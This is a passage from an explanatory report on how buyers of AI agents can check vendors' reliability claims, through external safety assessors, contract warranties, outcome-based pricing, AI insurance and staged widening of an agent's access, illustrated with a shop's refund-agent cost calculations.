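OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but customers may be setting agents' permissions in the meantime.

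Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Even an honest evaluator might hesitate to publish a damaging report about a client that important to its business. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

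None of these evaluators is testing a customer's refund agent. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The paper is about AI companies, but a customer adds its own tools, credentials and policies, which the evaluators never see. No test of Claude Opus 4.6 could have found the powerful token in PocketOS's files. A good outside report can help a buyer judge a vendor's safety assurances about a model, but the buyer still has to test the agent it has built with that model.

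### Contracts that put money behind a claim

Under their standard contracts, vendors usually stand to lose little money if their claims prove false. Salesforce's standard agreement, for example, warrants that its services will work materially as the documentation describes. If they don't, the customer can end the contract and recover prepaid fees for the remaining term. The agreement also generally caps liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. These terms don't commit Salesforce to a success rate. Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* advises buyers to go beyond ordinary software terms and define in the contract who is liable for an agent's autonomous actions.

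A performance warranty still has value when the vendor's liability is capped. Take the two vendors from the earlier example, who charge $15 per action and promise to pay $5,000 for each mistake. Suppose each handles 12,000 actions a year, with liability capped at a year's fees, or $180,000. The 99.8% agent makes 24 mistakes, so its vendor pays $120,000 and keeps $60,000. The 98% agent makes 240 mistakes, which cost the shop $1.2 million. Its vendor pays out everything it earned, so it still has no reason to copy the offer. But the shop would still bear just over $1 million in losses, so it can't treat the warranty as a substitute for a refund limit.

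Pricing by result is a much weaker assurance than a warranty. In 2025 the customer service company Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation its agent Fin resolved. At that price, a vendor whose agent succeeds 98% of the time instead of 99.8% loses only about $18 in revenue per 1,000 cases. Intercom also counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, which could include someone who had believed a wrong answer, so a vendor on such terms is paid for errors that nobody notices. An organization that wants the price to reflect accuracy needs a definition of success that its own staff can check and a penalty closer to what a mistake costs.

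### What insurers will cover

An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to test the vendor's claim. But in 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

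A wrong refund is a purely financial loss, which general liability policies mostly don't cover. The shop would need to check whether its crime, cyber and professional liability policies would cover money its agent sent to a fraudster.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered it since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays out if the AI performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time instead of 95%, but a single mistake isn't enough. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining insurance with a standard for agents and audits against that standard.

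Armilla's approach helps with model updates, because it pays for a decline from a measured starting point. Somebody has to measure that starting point, and a buyer could ask to see the result. A vendor that can't get cover at a reasonable price may have a weak product, but these policies are new, and insurers have little claims history to base their prices on. The buyer learns more from a policy with a high limit and few exclusions than from the word "insured" on a product page.

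Of these arrangements, an uncapped warranty on the buyer's actual losses makes an exaggerated claim most expensive for the vendor. A refund of fees hardly deters exaggeration. A capped warranty can deter it if the cap is large relative to the vendor's profit, and insurance can if the premium depends on measured errors.

### Whether staged access reduces harm

Advice to widen an agent's access in stages is much easier to find than evidence that it works. *The Integrator Advantage* offers a plan but doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a design that could provide better evidence on limiting access. In this design, agents manage a computer network through interfaces that give them different degrees of direct control, and researchers replay the same faults with each interface. The researchers can then count the faults that lead to damage with one interface but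 not another. The design calls for a few hundred runs per setting to support a claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs.

Ordinary software offers some indirect evidence. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It then started releasing such updates in stages. Had it done so earlier, it could have stopped the release when the first group's computers crashed.

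Staging an agent's access should help in the same way with clustered errors that show up quickly. If the agent is allowed to handle only 5% of refunds alone, a day of misreading the refund policy costs the shop about $300 instead of the $6,000 in the earlier example. Staging helps much less with a fraud that takes four months to discover, because the agent may have passed through every stage by then.

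The approval stage can also make the agent seem more reliable than it is. Testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a month in which a clerk rejected nothing is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes. The shop can test the clerk by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue. After it removes the approval step, it can keep checking a random 5% of refunds. At 1,000 refunds a month, this costs $150 a month and yields 300 checks in half a year, enough to show an error rate below 1% if all 300 refunds are correct.

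Caution also costs money. In the first refund example, checking an agent that was wrong 2% of the time wasted $1,800 per 1,000 refunds. If the shop required 3,000 refunds without an error before it stopped checking, this agent would almost certainly never pass. The shop would keep paying for the checks, and customers would wait longer for their money. The vendor could also replace the model within three months, and the shop would then have measured an agent it can no longer buy.
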